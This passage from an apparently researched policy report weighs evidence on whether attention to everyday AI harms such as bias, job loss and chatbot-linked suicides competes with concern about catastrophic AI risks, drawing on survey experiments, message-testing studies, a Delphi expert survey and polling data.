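| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
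| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harms also rose, although only one rise was clearly more than chance. If reading about extinction had distracted people from these harms, the ratings should have fallen. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment, just missing the 5% significance threshold. Hoes and Gilardi did not find this fall again in the third experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive and precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. People in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

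This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a reader who learns to fear extinction stops caring about biased hiring software. It is much less informative about institutions, because a legislature has limited time to divide among bills, while a participant can rate every danger 9 out of 10. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

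All of these figures concern the reverse direction, whether attention to catastrophes reduces concern about immediate harms. The experiments also test the main direction, because the people who read only about immediate harms went on to rate existential risks. If attention to immediate harms reduces concern about catastrophes, those ratings should be lower than the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi plot the ratings but don't estimate the difference in the text of their article, so their headline result shouldn't be read as covering both directions. They have published the data, so another researcher could calculate the difference quickly. Judging by the precision of their other estimates, an experiment as large as the third would usually detect a change of 0.4 points on the ten-point scale but would often miss a change of 0.2 points.

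### Jobs and children move people more than extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, chosen at random from 18, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Each person saw each message three or four times. Because people had to choose, they couldn't rate everything highly, which makes this a better measure of attention than the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

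Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. But weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health, so people don't simply favor messages about frequent harms over messages about catastrophes. They may respond to dangers they can picture, and Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that news about global security raised the score for weapons.

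People can be concerned about extinction despite its low score. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% worry about losing control of AI, about the same share as worry about its effect on jobs (57%). As with climate change during the pandemic, people worry about the risk but don't focus on it.

They work for organizations that want the public to demand protection against catastrophes as well, and they propose to build that demand through public anger about everyday harms, such as suicides linked to chatbots. This anger could lead to laws that require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose liability, and protect whistleblowers. All of these measures could later help against catastrophes, which would be a clear case of work on frequent harms building defenses against rare ones.

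There is a little evidence that attention to a frequent harm increases interest in AI dangers more generally. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits about extinction, then jumped in August 2025 with the news of Adam Raine's suicide. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly at the same time. However, Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting political support.

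The second step is much less certain. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign could end with age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new abilities. The controls OpenAI introduced after the Raine lawsuit may protect teenagers, but they do nothing about pathogens. Even a law that requires testing before release helps against catastrophes only if the tests cover them or legislators later extend it. Trippenbach and colleagues compare the process to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into one environmental agenda, but they call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction.

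They also argue that politicians won't resist the industry unless people are mobilized around everyday harms. California is a partial counterexample. It passed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, shortly before their survey found that extinction was the weakest theme. General unease about AI may have helped the bill, but legislators did not need a mass movement to pass it.

### What experts expect mitigation to achieve

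Experts' concerns differ from the public's, though perhaps less than the debate suggests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who each named their top three concerns from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks were named by 26.8% of them, concentration of power by 23.5% and disinformation by 22.1%, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if they had chosen at random. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, mostly a frequent harm, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth in expected severity. AI researchers in general may worry even less about the extreme dangers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggests existential risk is not their main concern.

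The survey of 272 experts used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how severe each risk would be by 2030 in two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments carry on as they are. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts," which the researchers deliberately left undefined. Expected severity fell for every risk in the second scenario, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The chance of a catastrophic outcome fell by more for some risks than others:

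| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts evidently think ordinary, affordable measures would prevent a large share of catastrophes. But none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would exceed 70%. The researchers caution against this kind of calculation, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and the experts never estimated the combined chance.

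The 5% floor also depends on a broad definition of catastrophe. An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. While testing the survey, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. The outcome did not have to be a single event, so enough separate frauds could add up to a catastrophe in this survey, though not under SB 53. For some of the 24 risks, the experts may have been forecasting a very large total of frequent harms.

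There are other reasons to treat the percentages as rough. Each expert rated only risks in their own specialty, so some risks had as few as 34 raters, and specialists may overrate the dangers they study. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate records do. The reductions may be larger for the worst risks partly because higher estimates have more room to fall. The experts also imagined both kinds of work improving together, so their answers don't show whether money spent on one would help or hurt the other.

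### The argument over distraction

People who want less talk of extinction usually argue that attention and political capital are scarce. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out but must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention."

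*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of this argument, in which talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, and the investment this attracts distracts from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment doesn't have to mean less work on present harms. Companies also show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. This suggests that, inside companies, work on frequent harms may be more likely to displace defenses against rare catastrophes than the reverse, since neglecting a pathogen filter may not damage a company's brand for years.

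In late 2023, one AI governance researcher, who leaned toward the catastrophe side of the debate, checked whether the surge of interest in extinction that spring had displaced other work. The record was mostly reassuring:

- President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers.
- The Ford and MacArthur foundations continued to make large grants to groups working on present harms, and ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work.
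- Well-known critics of present-day AI gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- Interest in extinction had no clear effect on Google searches for most present harms. It went with somewhat fewer searches for copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League.

The strongest evidence on the other side was Britain's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions of risks concerned extreme dangers. The organizers said other international and national processes were better suited to harms such as bias. The researcher rightly considered each piece of evidence weak. Interest in AI of every kind was rising fast in 2023, so work on present harms could have grown, but less than it otherwise would have. Changes in opinion can also take more than a few months to affect grants.

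The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Kapoor's coauthor, has since said he was wrong about the distraction argument, both for individuals and for the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the AI safety and AI ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

These checks all test whether attention to catastrophic risks crowds out concern about present harms, which is the reverse of this report's question. Those who see the two concerns as complements also give reasons why addressing present harms could help prevent catastrophes. Tokson and colleagues argue that a political culture that recognizes one AI danger is more open to recognizing another, and that infighting holds back both causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that present harms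 may themselves make a catastrophe more likely. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods leave people unwilling to believe health officials, an engineered virus will spread further. Reducing the falsehoods would then protect against the virus even if the work produced no reusable filter or law.

Some people who worry mainly about extinction are less optimistic. One of them welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's result and agreed that most measures against one kind of harm are neutral or helpful for the other. But he thought disputes over AI ethics had made the word "safety" so unwelcome in the Trump administration that officials were slower to listen to warnings about catastrophe. Others fear that people who see bias or job losses as the real problem will draw money and talent away from research on controlling AI, and will accept more powerful models as long as those faults don't appear. It is plausible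 that attention to frequent harms crowds out defenses against catastrophe or gives false reassurance in these ways, but supporters of this view have collected even less evidence than the researcher who checked the reverse claim in 2023.

### What people say and what institutions fund

Polls give little sign that the public sees a trade-off between addressing frequent AI harms and preventing rare catastrophes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

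Both kinds of worry have also grown in recent years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports more worry about job losses. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has hardly changed. This would be hard to explain if people had a fixed amount of worry, unless the extra worry displaced concern about something other than AI. But more capable models could have increased both worries, which would hide a modest effect of one on the other.

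Support is easy to express when it requires no trade-offs. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues higher. A politician who reads such polls has little reason to spend money on AI dangers of either kind, and a company has little reason to expect customers to reward it for doing so.

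Nobody can yet compare these preferences with spending, since AI companies don't publish how they split their safety budgets. But a survey could at least ask people to divide a fixed safety budget between fraud and pathogens, after half of them had read about a wave of AI scams. If the readers moved money from pathogens to fraud while remaining just as worried about both, the experiment would show the pattern that the COVID-19 studies found for climate change, this time with a frequent harm drawing resources from a rare catastrophe. Running it on the officials and managers who control real budgets would be harder, but their answers would matter more.
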